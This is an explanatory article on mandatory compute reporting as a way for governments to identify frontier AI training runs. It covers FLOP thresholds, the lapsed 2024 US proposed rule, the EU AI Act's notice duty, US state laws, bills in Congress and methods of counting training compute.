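# Mandatory compute reporting as a way to identify frontier AI training runs

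## What compute reporting is and what it is meant to reveal

Mandatory compute reporting is a legal duty to tell a government about very large amounts of computing power used for artificial intelligence (AI). The law sets a threshold, and a company above it must report who it is, what it is training or which machines it holds, and how large the training run or installation is. The United States introduced such a duty by executive order in October 2023 and revoked the order in January 2025. The European Union has one in its AI Act.

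Governments hope to learn from compute reports who is carrying out frontier training runs, which are meant to produce a model that is the most capable of its time or close to it. Belfield (2024) notes in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* that, until recently, a government heard of a new leading model only when the developer announced it or volunteered a warning.

### Training runs, chips and clusters

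An AI model of this kind is a very large collection of numbers, called parameters, in a fixed arrangement. In a training run, a developer runs data through the model, measures how far off its predictions are, and adjusts the parameters to make the next predictions slightly better, repeating these steps a huge number of times. Training runs have usually begun with a long stage called pre-training, on a broad mass of text and other data. Shorter stages follow, using fine-tuning on narrower data or reinforcement learning, in which people or programs score the model's outputs and the developer adjusts the parameters to produce higher-scoring ones. When people use the trained model, each answer it produces is called an "inference", and the parameters stay the same.

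The size of a training run is measured in FLOP (floating-point operations), the total number of arithmetic steps it takes. FLOP/s, operations per second, measures speed. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* (Pistillo, Van Arsdale et al.) compares FLOP to the distance a car has travelled and FLOP/s to how fast it is going; a chip's theoretical peak is then the car's top speed. AI chips are processors that perform very many of these operations at once. In an example from *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024), an Nvidia A100 chip with a peak of 312 trillion FLOP/s performs about 1.9 × 10²⁰ FLOP in a week. At that rate, a single chip would need about 10,000 years to complete a run of 10²⁶ FLOP, the threshold in the 2023 US executive order.

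So developers use many chips together. A cluster is a set of AI chips networked so that they can work on one job, and those at the frontier hold tens of thousands of them. The size of a run follows from four numbers:

run (FLOP) = number of chips × top speed per chip (FLOP/s) × utilisation × running time (seconds)

Utilisation is the share of the theoretical top speed that a real training run achieves.

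### Why governments look at compute

Governments want to know which models can do dangerous things, but nobody can test a model before it exists. Developers can report compute earlier, and compute has tracked capability. The evidence comes from regularities called scaling laws. As developers train with more compute, data and parameters, prediction error falls fairly smoothly, and lower error tends to go with better performance on practical tasks. Developers have invested heavily in the expectation that this pattern will continue. According to Pistillo and colleagues, the compute used to train notable and frontier models grew four- to fivefold a year between 2010 and May 2024.

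Compute is only indirectly linked to risk, though. It correlates with prediction error, which correlates with capability, which in turn correlates with risk. None of these correlations is perfect, so Heim and Koessler call compute "a very crude proxy for risk". The link has also weakened since they wrote. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, points to capability gains that developers now get from the later training stages and from extra computation while the model is in use. A very large run still shows that a developer is spending at frontier scale, but tests are needed to determine whether the resulting model is dangerous. Heim and Koessler therefore want compute to serve as an initial filter that decides which models get a closer look.

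A developer knows at least roughly how much compute a training run will use before it starts. According to Erben and colleagues, the estimate is typically very uncertain three to twelve months before training, while the company is planning its infrastructure. Two to six weeks before the start, the developer can base the estimate on data from small trial runs. In the last days to two weeks, when the chips are committed and the configuration is final, the developer has a high-confidence figure and has not yet used most of the compute.

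Developers estimate a training run's compute in advance partly because so much money is at stake. Heim and Koessler put the computing cost of a 10²⁶ FLOP run at about $70 million, excluding staff and earlier experiments and assuming a rental price they call optimistic. The cost also keeps universities and small firms below a well-placed threshold, though it falls over time as chips improve. Developers also have a reason not to shrink a run to stay under the threshold, since using less compute with a given method generally produces a weaker model.

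Sastry, Heim and colleagues, in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), contrast chips with data, algorithms and trained models, which people can copy very easily. Chips are physical objects that can be counted. A cluster of 20,000 Nvidia H100 chips draws more than 25 megawatts before cooling, so it needs a large building, permits and a power connection. One company, TSMC in Taiwan, makes the large majority of the most advanced AI chips.

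Henry Kissinger and Graham Allison argued in 2023 that nuclear weapons are tangible and countable, whereas the major advances in AI happen in people's minds and in laboratories. They are right about ideas, but developers have still needed a great many chips to turn new ideas into frontier models, and the case for compute reporting depends on that staying true. Even then, Sastry and colleagues concede, finding a data centre does not show which models its chips are training or running, and most data centres do plenty of work unrelated to AI.

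### The run and the cluster

A reporting rule can apply to anyone who trains a model using more than a certain amount of compute, to anyone who has a computing cluster above a certain speed, or to both. The 2023 US executive order on AI covered both, with thresholds of 10²⁶ total operations for a training run and 10²⁰ operations per second for a cluster.

Put those two thresholds to work on two invented companies.

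- Company A owns a cluster with a top speed of 2 × 10²⁰ FLOP/s and uses every chip to answer customers' requests. It has to report the cluster, and it has no run to report.
- Company B trains on a cluster with a top speed of 5 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s, half the threshold. At 40 per cent utilisation it completes 2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP each second and reaches 10²⁶ after five million seconds, or about 58 days. It has to report the run, and nobody has to report the cluster.

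Both companies are realistic. Inference takes up most AI computing. Nvidia and Amazon Web Services put it at 80 to 90 per cent of the workload, in estimates from 2021 or earlier cited by Sastry and colleagues. 58 days is close to the low end of the two to six months that Erben and colleagues give for a full training run.

Many developers rent their chips from a cloud provider, so the company that knows about the cluster may not be the one that knows about the run. A government can use a list of clusters to see where a frontier run could take place, and a run notice to learn that a particular developer claims to be carrying one out. With both, it can at least ask whether the declared cluster is fast enough for the declared run and what the other large clusters are doing.

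### Four questions for any reporting rule

Whether such reports can reliably reveal frontier training depends on four questions.

1. Does the duty cover the run? A frontier run may fall just below the threshold, or take place in a country where the rule has no force. The developer then stays silent without breaking any law.
2. Is the report correct? The compute, the dates, the location and the name of the developer have to be true.
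3. Are the reports complete? Everyone who ought to have filed has to have filed, for every run or cluster.
4. Do they arrive in time to matter? A report after the run can be exact about the compute, but it comes too late for anyone to ask for precautions during training.

The failures compound, even when no single part of the system looks bad. If the duty covers 90 per cent of frontier runs, developers declare 90 per cent of those, 90 per cent of the declarations are correct, and 90 per cent of the correct ones arrive in time, the government has a correct and timely report on about 66 per cent of frontier runs (0.9⁴).

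The second and third questions are easy to confuse, and nuclear inspectors learned from experience to separate them. Under most safeguards agreements, a state declares its nuclear material to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that none of it goes into weapons. According to an IAEA account, checking historically began with the correctness of the state's initial report. In 1991 the agency uncovered a covert weapons programme in Iraq. In 1995, according to a chronology by the US Department of Energy (2021), the agency's Board reaffirmed that verification under the agreements should cover both the correctness and the completeness of what states declare. The IAEA (2013) treats this as a right and an obligation.

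Of the two, completeness is still much harder to verify. According to Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024*, 137 states had both a standard agreement and an additional protocol, which gives inspectors wider access. The agency concluded that all nuclear material remained in peaceful use in 75 of them. For 61 others, it could conclude this only for declared material, because it was still evaluating possible undeclared activity. That narrower conclusion is not a finding against those states, whose declarations may well be complete.

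Compute reports have the same gap. Imagine that a regulator receives seven run reports in a year, audits every one, and finds every figure right. The seven files would look exactly the same if developers had carried out seven reportable runs, or eight, or fifteen. Correctness belongs to each report taken singly. Completeness is a ratio:

completeness = runs declared ÷ runs that should have been declared

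and the filings supply only the top line. The bottom one has to come from somewhere else, such as a cloud provider's records, chip sales, electricity use or an employee who talks. Nor can the regulator treat the honest seven as a sample of the rest, since a developer with something to hide has the best reason not to file.

Erben and colleagues make the same division for the EU, between providers who under-report the compute of a run and providers who never declare it. Under-reporting can also lead to a run not being declared. If a developer counts a run of 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP as 9 × 10²⁵, whether by mistake or deliberately, the run appears to fall below an American-style threshold and the developer files nothing.

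### How reliable the reports need to be

How much of this a government should worry about depends on what it wants the reports for.

The least demanding purpose of compute reporting is to show who is at the frontier and how fast it is moving. A government that wants to forecast progress or decide which companies to talk to can tolerate some errors. At the past decade's growth rate, training compute doubles roughly every six months, so a figure that is wrong by a factor of two misplaces a developer by about half a year. A late report still helps show the trend. Omitting a run may do little harm if the developer has reported other runs or its chip purchases are public, but it does matter if the government did not otherwise know about the developer.

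Reports need to be more accurate and timely when they trigger safety duties. The report then determines whether a developer must test the model, secure it against theft or assess its risks, so an unreported run may also go untested. Accuracy matters most near the threshold, where a small counting error can change a company's legal duties, and the report must arrive before those duties are meant to take effect. The duties also give developers a motive to avoid reporting. For models released to the public, Erben and colleagues suggest that regulators look for those that perform unusually well for their reported compute. Regulators can't do this for models that a company keeps for its own use, where Sastry and colleagues argue that some of the gravest risks could arise.

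An international agreement that limits what the parties may train sets the hardest standard for compute reporting. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's brief *Verification of Frontier AI* lists what verification could do for such an agreement: detect violations, deter them, and let parties demonstrate that they comply. A rival's accurate report on its ordinary runs does little to help detect violations. Records of 19 out of 20 large runs are nearly worthless for this purpose if the missing run is the one the agreement forbids. The Board therefore holds that self-reporting does not replace outside verification. The parties do not need certainty, but they do need a good chance of catching a forbidden run in time to respond, even when a state is trying to hide it.

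A looser arrangement, in which states exchange information only to calm suspicions, can work with less. Sastry and colleagues cite the Cold War "missile gap", when mistaken estimates of Soviet missiles created pressure in the United States to build more of its own. They expect openness about compute to ease similar fears, though they say it could sometimes intensify a race. They also warn that a government office holding everyone's compute reports would be a prime target for spies. Collecting more detail to make the reports reliable would give those spies more to steal.

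## The reporting rules tried so far and those in force

In 2024 the United States drafted a detailed compute-reporting rule that covered both training runs and clusters, but it never took effect. The laws now in force in the European Union and in American states require less, and the bills before Congress at the end of 2026 mostly cover what happens after a model exists.

### Executive Order 14110 and the rule that followed

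President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023. Section 4.2 required the Secretary of Commerce to collect two kinds of report. Companies developing a "dual-use foundation model", or showing an intent to develop one, had to describe their training plans, how they protected the model against theft, and its results in red-team tests, in which testers deliberately look for dangerous abilities and weaknesses. Anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a large computing cluster had to report its existence, location and computing power.

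The order defined a dual-use foundation model as one that is trained on broad data, has at least tens of billions of parameters, works in many contexts, and performs well, or could easily be modified to perform well, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, such as helping a non-expert make a biological weapon. A developer can't know before training whether a model will have such capabilities, so the order also set provisional thresholds of 10²⁶ operations for a training run and 10²³ for a model trained mainly on biological sequence data.

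Commerce had 90 days to start collecting information. On 26 January 2024, two days before the deadline, its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which also runs US export controls, sent a mandatory survey to companies it had identified as developing or planning potential dual-use foundation models (Federal Register, 2024). BIS called the survey a pilot in its press release, *Commerce Proposes Reporting Requirements for Frontier AI Developers and Compute Providers* (2024).

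A survey like this reaches only companies the sender already knows about, so BIS could learn a lot about those developers but very little about whether others exist. The Defense Production Act, which BIS relied on, also keeps the answers confidential, so outsiders can't judge how accurate such reports are from the only data collection the US has carried out.

The rule that BIS proposed on 11 September 2024 would have shifted the burden. Companies above a threshold would have had to come forward themselves, in these steps:

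1. On 15 January, 15 April, 15 July and 15 October, a company sends BIS an email if it is carrying out a training run above 10²⁶ operations, or acquiring or building a cluster with a top speed above 10²⁰ operations per second. It must also include anything of the kind that it plans for the next six months.
2. BIS replies with questions about the training, the security of the model, its red-team results and any other matter of safety or national security. The company has 30 calendar days to answer.
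3. If a filing is incomplete, the company has 14 days to correct it. If BIS wants an answer clarified, the company has seven days, though it can ask for more.
4. A company that has filed once and then has nothing further to report must say so every quarter. After seven such statements in a row it can stop until it has something to report again.

The proposed text covered any training run above 10²⁶ operations, whether or not the developer thought the model dangerous. Companies therefore did not have to judge the danger of their own models, which they had an incentive to understate. "Training" included fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as well as pre-training.

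Suppose a company decides in March to begin a large run on 1 June. It has to notify BIS by 15 April. If BIS sends its questions on 1 May, the answers are due on 31 May, the day before training starts. So for a run planned well ahead, the government would have had both a notice and some detail before the developer used any compute.

Quarterly reporting would have worked less well for late decisions, because BIS might have learned of a run only after it finished. Suppose a company decided on 20 July to start the 58-day run from the earlier example on 1 August. It would have had nothing to report on 15 July, and training would have finished on 28 September, before the next notice was due on 15 October. A company building a new data centre for a run would rarely move so fast, but one that already had the chips might, as might one that planned a run of 8 × 10²⁵ operations and decided halfway through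 to extend it. Requiring companies to notify BIS within a few days of any such decision, in addition to the quarterly filings, would have closed this gap.

The "nothing to report" statements were sensible. For seven quarters, or 21 months, a company hiding a run would have had to send the government a false statement, which is bolder than failing to report and leaves a document for investigators to find. But the requirement covered only companies that had already filed, so a developer that had never filed could stay silent.

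The duty applied to US citizens and permanent residents, to anyone located in the United States, and to organisations formed under US law, including their foreign branches, so an American company could not avoid it by training abroad. A foreign company with no American subsidiary could have rented American chips over the internet without having to report the run, although the cluster's American owner would have had to report the cluster if it was large enough.

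BIS estimated that zero to 15 companies exceeded the thresholds at the time, and that reporting would take them 5,000 hours a year in total. With 15 companies, that is about 333 hours each, or roughly two months of one person's work. According to the Federal Register, the 10²⁶ threshold then exceeded "all or virtually all models in use", so BIS was building the system slightly before the models it was meant to cover.

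BIS proposed no routine for checking the reports. Its "corrections" procedure covered only filings that were visibly incomplete, so a complete but false filing would have passed. The proposed rule, the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), also contains no penalty of its own. The Defense Production Act makes it a crime to wilfully refuse to provide information the government is entitled to demand under the Act, but the maximum penalty is a $10,000 fine, a year in prison, or both. The fine is trivial beside a training run costing tens of millions of dollars, though the prison term might deter executives more.

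### The dispute over the Defense Production Act

Congress had passed no law on reporting AI training, so the order relied on the Defense Production Act of 1950, which lets the president steer American industry to support national defence. Section 705 allows the president to demand reports and records, take sworn testimony, and inspect premises where this is "necessary or appropriate" to administer the Act. The president may expressly use these powers to study whether American industry can support national defence.

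Commerce argued that makers of military vehicles, signals-intelligence equipment and cybersecurity software already use AI, and that dual-use foundation models could improve all of these products. It said the government may need to encourage companies to develop such models, or particular kinds of them. Commerce argued that to decide this, the government has to know how many American companies are developing these models, plan to develop them, or own the hardware to do so.

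This argument supports run notices and cluster notices fairly directly. Justifying the safety questions took more steps. An unreliable model could cause an accident in a weapon or a vehicle, so the government needs test results before defence contractors adopt it. A model that hostile actors can tamper with is no use to the military, so the government needs to know about cybersecurity. Adversaries or terrorists might use a model to make weapons, so the government needs to know about dangerous abilities so it can prepare the defence industry.

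Republican critics of the order objected that Congress wrote the Act to secure supplies for national defence, and that the administration was using it to supervise a commercial technology. The objection has some merit, because the questions could extend to self-replicating models and to software that influences public events, which are far removed from defence supplies. The bureau also strengthened the critics' case when it said in its press release that the information would be vital for ensuring that AI technologies "meet stringent standards for safety and reliability", although the proposed rule set no such standards.

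However, the Act's definition of national defence includes homeland security and the protection of critical infrastructure, and the Act gives the president considerable discretion in using its power to obtain information. BIS has long used this power to survey industries about their production, supply chains, research and investment. The rule would have required companies to answer questions but would not have stopped them from training or releasing anything.

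The run and cluster notices were the easiest part of the scheme to defend. Asking which companies have large computing plants, and what they are about to make with them, resembles an ordinary industrial survey, though such surveys don't usually repeat every quarter indefinitely. Requiring detailed safety results from every developer, including those with no defence business, is harder to reconcile with the law's purpose. A government that wanted only to identify frontier runs could have asked for less and had a stronger legal case. The policy ended before any court had to choose between the two readings.

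President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025. Three days later he told officials to review everything the government had done under it and to suspend, revise or rescind whatever conflicted with his new policy. Commerce had not finalized its rule, so the quarterly reports never began. Whether or not Commerce has since withdrawn the proposal, it has no legal force, because a proposed rule is not binding and this one cites the revoked order as part of its authority.

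### The European Union's two-week notice

Among the European and American laws now in force, only the EU's AI Act requires a notice based on the compute used to train a particular model. Under Article 51, the law presumes that a general-purpose AI model has "high-impact capabilities", and so poses systemic risk, once its training has used more than 10²⁵ FLOP, a tenth of the American figure. Article 52 requires the provider to notify the European Commission without delay, and no later than two weeks after the model meets this condition or "it becomes known that it will be met". The duty has applied since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to fine providers of such models since August 2026.

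The second half of that deadline matters most. Company B, the invented developer in the previous section, completes 2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP each second, so it passes 10²⁵ FLOP after 500,000 seconds, or just under six days. If the two weeks started only then, the notice would be due on about day 20 of a 58-day run. But the company knew long before training began that the run would pass 10²⁵. On the plain words of the article, the two weeks began when it knew this, so the notice should usually arrive before training or close to its start. In its July 2025 guidelines, the Commission likewise tells providers to estimate the compute before a large pre-training run and to notify if the estimate passes the threshold.

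The point at which a company "knows" is debatable, because its estimate becomes firm only shortly before training, as Erben and colleagues' account of planning showed. A cautious developer would notify at the first estimate above 10²⁵. A less cautious one could say it did not know the run would exceed the threshold until the configuration was final, and might then notify a week or two into training. That argument is weak for a frontier run, which exceeds the threshold so many times over that even a very uncertain estimate would be above it.

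The notice must contain enough information to show that the model meets the condition. The provider can argue at the same time that its model is an exception and poses no systemic risk despite its size, but the Commission may reject the argument. If the Commission learns of a systemic-risk model that nobody has reported, it can designate the model itself. It can also demand documents and evaluate models. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3 per cent of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

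The European rule is weaker on coverage. It binds those who place a model on the EU market, so an American or Chinese developer that sells there has to notify the Commission, wherever its chips are. A developer that keeps a model for its own research, or sells it only outside the EU, probably doesn't have to notify the Commission, even though this may be the kind of model a government most wants to know about. The Act also doesn't require anyone to report a cluster, so the Commission receives developers' reports on their models but no list of the places where other models could have been trained.

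Article 52 also requires the Commission to publish and update a list of models with systemic risk, while protecting trade secrets. It is unclear whether the Commission has done so or how many notices it has received. A public list could let employees, competitors and researchers notice that a model is missing, which they can't do when the notices are confidential.

### California, New York and Illinois

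California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, has been in force since January 2026. It kept the 10²⁶ threshold from the revoked order. The proposed federal rule would have required a company that passed this threshold to file a notice, whereas SB 53 classifies the company as a "frontier developer" and gives it duties that mostly concern its safety practices.

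A company becomes a frontier developer when it trains such a model or begins to, and the compute count includes later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material changes. Every frontier developer must publish a report when it releases a new frontier model. It must also tell the state's Office of Emergency Services about a critical safety incident within 15 days, or tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Large developers, those with more than $500 million in annual revenue, must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and send the office summaries of the risks from using their own models internally, normally every three months. A large developer that breaks these rules faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation.

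SB 53 does not require companies to report computing clusters or to announce that they have started a training run. The report on a new model is due when the developer releases it, after the training compute has been used. The summaries of risk from internal use may come sooner and can cover models that are never released to the public, which the EU's notice may miss. But a developer could write an honest summary without stating when a run took place or how much compute it used.

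New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027, according to Tam's *United States*, a survey of the new state laws. Its final version shares much of the structure of California's law, including the 10²⁶ threshold and the $500 million revenue test, but shortens the deadline for reporting safety incidents to 72 hours. It also creates an office in the state's Department of Financial Services where large frontier developers must register. Penalties are up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones.

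Registration gives New York a useful list of companies, since an official who sees a new name on it knows whom to call. The list does not cover individual training runs, and because of the revenue test, it can omit a company that trains before it sells, such as a well-funded laboratory that spends a billion dollars on its first model while earning almost nothing. New York, like California, does not ask for reports on clusters.

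Tam describes Illinois's SB 315 as instead requiring annual independent audits of developers' compliance, beginning in 2028, and mentions no requirement to report individual training runs or clusters. When the bill passed, Hashim's *The campaign to stop federal AI laws is backfiring* called third-party audits "the new table stakes" for any federal deal. An auditor inside a company could well find an undisclosed training run. But an annual audit could come many months after the run ended, and it covers only companies that the state already knows are subject to the law.

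Other states have had more difficulty passing such rules. Utah's HB 286 would have applied to developers training above 10²⁶ operations, with the heaviest duties for those earning at least $500 million a year. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that the bill passed a House committee without dissent but died in the state Senate after the White House said it was "categorically opposed".

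California may go further. On 18 November 2026 Governor Gavin Newsom released recommendations from a group of experts. According to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026), the experts propose independent testing and verification through every stage of training, development and deployment, and a state power to cap the use of AI to develop more advanced AI. If California enacted the recommendations in that form, it would need some kind of notice before or during a training run, because an outside verifier can't examine a model during training without knowing that training is under way.

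CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* reports signs of a consensus on frontier AI rules, centred on companies writing and publishing safety frameworks. This helps explain why the state laws do so little to identify runs. The lawmakers wanted to know how a handful of well-known companies behave. A published framework can be a better guide to a company's conduct than a compute figure, but it doesn't help find a company that nobody had in mind.

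### The proposals in Congress

Federal law still does not require AI developers to report training compute. By early December 2026, several bills had been proposed to regulate frontier models. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three of them: the FRONTIER Act, the SAFE AI Act and the MONITOR Act. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system for evaluating advanced models, and let the government block dangerous ones. If passed, any of them would expressly grant the authority that the 2023 order had to draw from a defence statute.

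Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act in July 2026. Rep. Trahan's office's summary of that version, *FRONTIER Act section by section* (2026), defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, counting the original run and any later substantial modification. An entity that has "initiated training of" such a model is a frontier developer, even if the training is unfinished. Higher tiers depend on how much a developer and its affiliates have spent on AI development over the previous 36 months, a better test than revenue for catching a company that spends heavily before it sells anything.

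That wording covers a developer early enough for a notice before training to make sense, but as California shows, a law can cover a developer without requiring it to announce a run. Trahan released an outline of a revised version on 19 November. A week later, Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reported that the revision would leave more protective state laws in place and that no bill text had yet appeared. Hashim and colleagues call it the least prescriptive of the three bills, with no binding federal safety standards. Their comparison mentions no duty to report a run or a cluster.

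The SAFE AI Act comes from Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer, and was the only one of the three with formal support from both parties. It would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before the companies use them internally or release them. These evaluators wouldn't have to rely on a quarterly email, but how much they learn about training would depend on what the company is required to show them. The government would also still need to find companies that have no evaluator.

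The draft would also let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department's AI testing body, require companies to stay within limits on the growth of their models' capabilities or on "inputs to the development of frontier models". Compute is an obvious input to limit, and enforcing a cap on it would require compute reports, perhaps far more frequent ones than BIS proposed in 2024. The published descriptions of the bill do not spell out such a reporting duty. The sponsors' announcement, Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), lists safety frameworks, incident reports and civil penalties. Most of the measures would begin only 18 months after enactment, when the largest runs would be about eight times bigger at the growth rate cited earlier.

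Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, whose announcement Targeted News Service carried on 3 December, would require developers of advanced models to get approval before release. This would make it hard to sell an unreported model openly. But the approval comes at the end of training, and Hashim and colleagues describe it as a condition of release, so a company that trained a model and kept it in-house would have no obvious reason to apply.

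CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* reported in October that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, had taken its own draft bill to members of Congress. The draft builds on a framework the company published in June. The bill would cover only developers of very large models whose yearly AI revenue exceeds $500 million or whose yearly AI research budget exceeds $1 billion. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) lists requirements for testing, published safety plans, reports on new models, whistleblower protection and incident reports to Commerce. Outside evaluators would have to tell Commerce about an imminent risk within 72 hours. The summary does not mention any requirement to give notice of training runs or to report computing clusters.

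Critics attacked the draft mainly for overriding state laws and for weak enforcement. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, quoted by thezvi in *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*, was less critical. He preferred its rules on auditors' access to information to those in the FRONTIER Act, but warned that they had "Fourth Amendment problems", meaning conflicts with the constitutional limits on searches. His warning applies to any reporting law that lets someone enter a company to check its filings. Even if the law is clear about who may demand a report, it can leave open how far an inspector may go to verify it.

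At the end of November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, went beyond his company's draft. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) reports that he proposed, among other measures, a mandatory risk assessment before a company trains an advanced model. These assessments would give the government advance notice of training if companies had to submit them. If companies only had to keep them on file, the government would learn of a run when it asked to see the file.

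The AI Kill Switch Act, from Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, uses compute to define which systems it covers but would not identify any training runs. It covers systems that cost more than $100 million to train at US cloud prices. If the operator offers the system to others, the system must also have brought in at least $500 million in revenue in the previous year. At the price that Heim and Koessler assumed, $100 million buys about 1.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP. If compute became half as expensive, a run of 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP would cost $70 million and fall outside the definition. The revenue test is a larger obstacle to identifying runs, since a model still in training has earned nothing. The bill requires operators to report incidents to the Department of Homeland Security within 15 days, with penalties of up to $2 million a day, or $20 million for defying an emergency order.

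None of these proposals is close to certain. Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, but the AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) found no clear consensus on which core ideas could reach final legislation. It lists safety standards, continuous independent evaluation, incident reporting and transparency rules as the leading ideas, but not a duty to report training runs.

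In the table, a dash marks a point that the published accounts of a law or bill leave open.

| Rule and status | Trigger | Who files | Timing | Clusters | Recipient | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US proposed rule, 2024 (never in force) | Run above 10²⁶ operations, or large cluster | US persons and companies | Quarterly, looking six months ahead | Yes | BIS, Commerce Department | None in the rule; up to $10,000 or a year in prison, or both, under the Defense Production Act |
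| EU AI Act, Article 52 (in force) | Training compute above 10²⁵ FLOP | Provider placing the model on the EU market | Within two weeks of meeting the threshold or knowing that the model will meet it | No | European Commission | Up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |
| California SB 53 (in force) | 10²⁶ operations defines the developer; releases and incidents trigger reports | Frontier developers, with more duties above $500 million revenue | At release; 15 days for most incidents; internal-risk summaries usually every three months | No | The public and the Office of Emergency Services | Up to $1 million per violation |
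| New York RAISE Act (from January 2027) | 10²⁶ operations and $500 million revenue | Large frontier developers | Registration; 72 hours for incidents; no notice for each run | No | Office in the Department of Financial Services | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million |
| Illinois SB 315 (audits from 2028) | — | Developers subject to audit | Annual audit | None described | — | — |
| FRONTIER Act (bill; revision in outline) | 10²⁶ operations, including a run already begun; higher tiers by spending | Frontier developers | No run notice described | None described | Commerce Department | — |
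| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | — | Frontier developers | Tests before internal use or release; no run notice described | None described | Commerce Department | Civil penalties |
| MONITOR Act (bill) | Release of an advanced model | Developer seeking approval | Before release | None described | Commerce Department | — |
| Anthropic's draft | Very large models, plus $500 million AI revenue or $1 billion research spending | Largest developers; outside evaluators | Reports on new models and incidents; 72 hours for evaluators who find an imminent risk | None described | Commerce Department | — |
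| AI Kill Switch Act (bill) | More than $100 million in training compute, plus a revenue test | Operators of covered systems | 15 days after an incident | None described | Department of Homeland Security | Up to $2 million a day; $20 million a day for defying an emergency order |

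## Setting the training threshold and counting the compute

Most of these rules work only if a developer can tell whether its training run exceeds a threshold of 10²⁵ or 10²⁶ operations. The arithmetic is easy, but deciding which computation to count is harder, and choosing a threshold that will still identify frontier runs two years later is harder still.

### Two ways to count a run

A developer can count from the model or from the machines. To count from the model, it needs the number of parameters and the number of training tokens, which are the words and pieces of words that make up the training text:

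training compute (FLOP) ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

The factor of six is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each training token. When the model makes its prediction, each parameter is used in two operations, one multiplication and one addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about twice as many operations, which adds four. The proposed US rule in the Federal Register included a note that a multiplication followed by an addition counts as two operations. Without that note, a company could have counted the pair as one and reported a run of 1.5 × 10²⁶ operations as 7.5 × 10²⁵.

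To count from the machines, the developer uses the formula from the first section: chips × top speed × utilisation × time.

Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released in July 2024, is a good test because Meta published the inputs for both methods. The model has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on 15.6 trillion tokens:

6 × (4.05 × 10¹¹) × (1.56 × 10¹³) ≈ 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP

Meta also reported 30.84 million hours of work on H100 chips, at a utilisation of 38 to 43 per cent. An H100 has a top speed of about 9.89 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s for the 16-bit arithmetic that Meta used. At 41 per cent utilisation, and with 3,600 seconds to the hour:

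(30.84 × 10⁶) × 3,600 × (9.89 × 10¹⁴) × 0.41 ≈ 4.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP

The second figure is 19 per cent higher, partly because the short formula leaves out some computation that grows with the length of each training text. When Erben and colleagues included that computation, the model-based count rose to 4.06 × 10²⁵. The chip-hours may also include restarts after faults and the later training stages. Both methods put Llama well above the European threshold and well below the American one, so the choice of method makes no legal difference here.

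Across 23 models for which developers had disclosed enough detail, Erben and colleagues found that the two counts differed by a factor of 1.4 on average. Frontier runs grow by that much in under three months, so the error hardly matters for following a trend, but it matters a great deal when a developer's two counts fall on either side of the threshold, such as 9 × 10²⁵ and 1.26 × 10²⁶. They propose that developers report both counts and that the regulator use the geometric mean, which is the square root of their product. In this example the mean is about 1.06 × 10²⁶, so the developer has to report. The European Commission's guidelines of July 2025 let the provider choose its method, as long as it believes its estimate is accurate to within 30 per cent.

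Larger errors come from putting the wrong number into a correct formula. A chip typically runs twice as fast in 8-bit arithmetic as in 16-bit, so a developer that uses the wrong top speed doubles or halves its result. Some models, called mixtures of experts, use only a fraction of their parameters for each token. If a model uses 40 billion of its 600 billion parameters per token, the developer should put 40 billion into the formula, because 600 billion would inflate the count fifteenfold.

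### What belongs in the total

Counting was simpler when nearly all the compute went into pre-training. Erben and colleagues estimate that one of the later stages for Llama 3.1, fine-tuning on example answers, used roughly 1 per cent as much compute as pre-training. *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI models and their compute, reports that most language models used to get about 100 times more compute in pre-training than afterwards. Around September 2024, developers found ways to use far more compute in the later stages, mainly through reinforcement learning, to produce "reasoning models" that work through a problem at length before answering. The Chinese developer DeepSeek used about a fifth of the compute for its R1 model on these stages.

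Compute for reinforcement learning is awkward to count because the model produces much of its own training material. The six-times formula covers the tokens the developer trains on, but writing each token takes another two operations per parameter, even in attempts the developer discards.

Generating training data can take far more compute than training on it. AlphaGo Zero, a 2017 program that learned the board game Go by playing against itself, used about 5.4 × 10¹³ FLOP to search for each move and about 10¹¹ FLOP to train on it. Counting only the training steps would have missed more than 99 per cent of the compute. Erben and colleagues would include the search, since the games were useful mainly for training that program at that stage.

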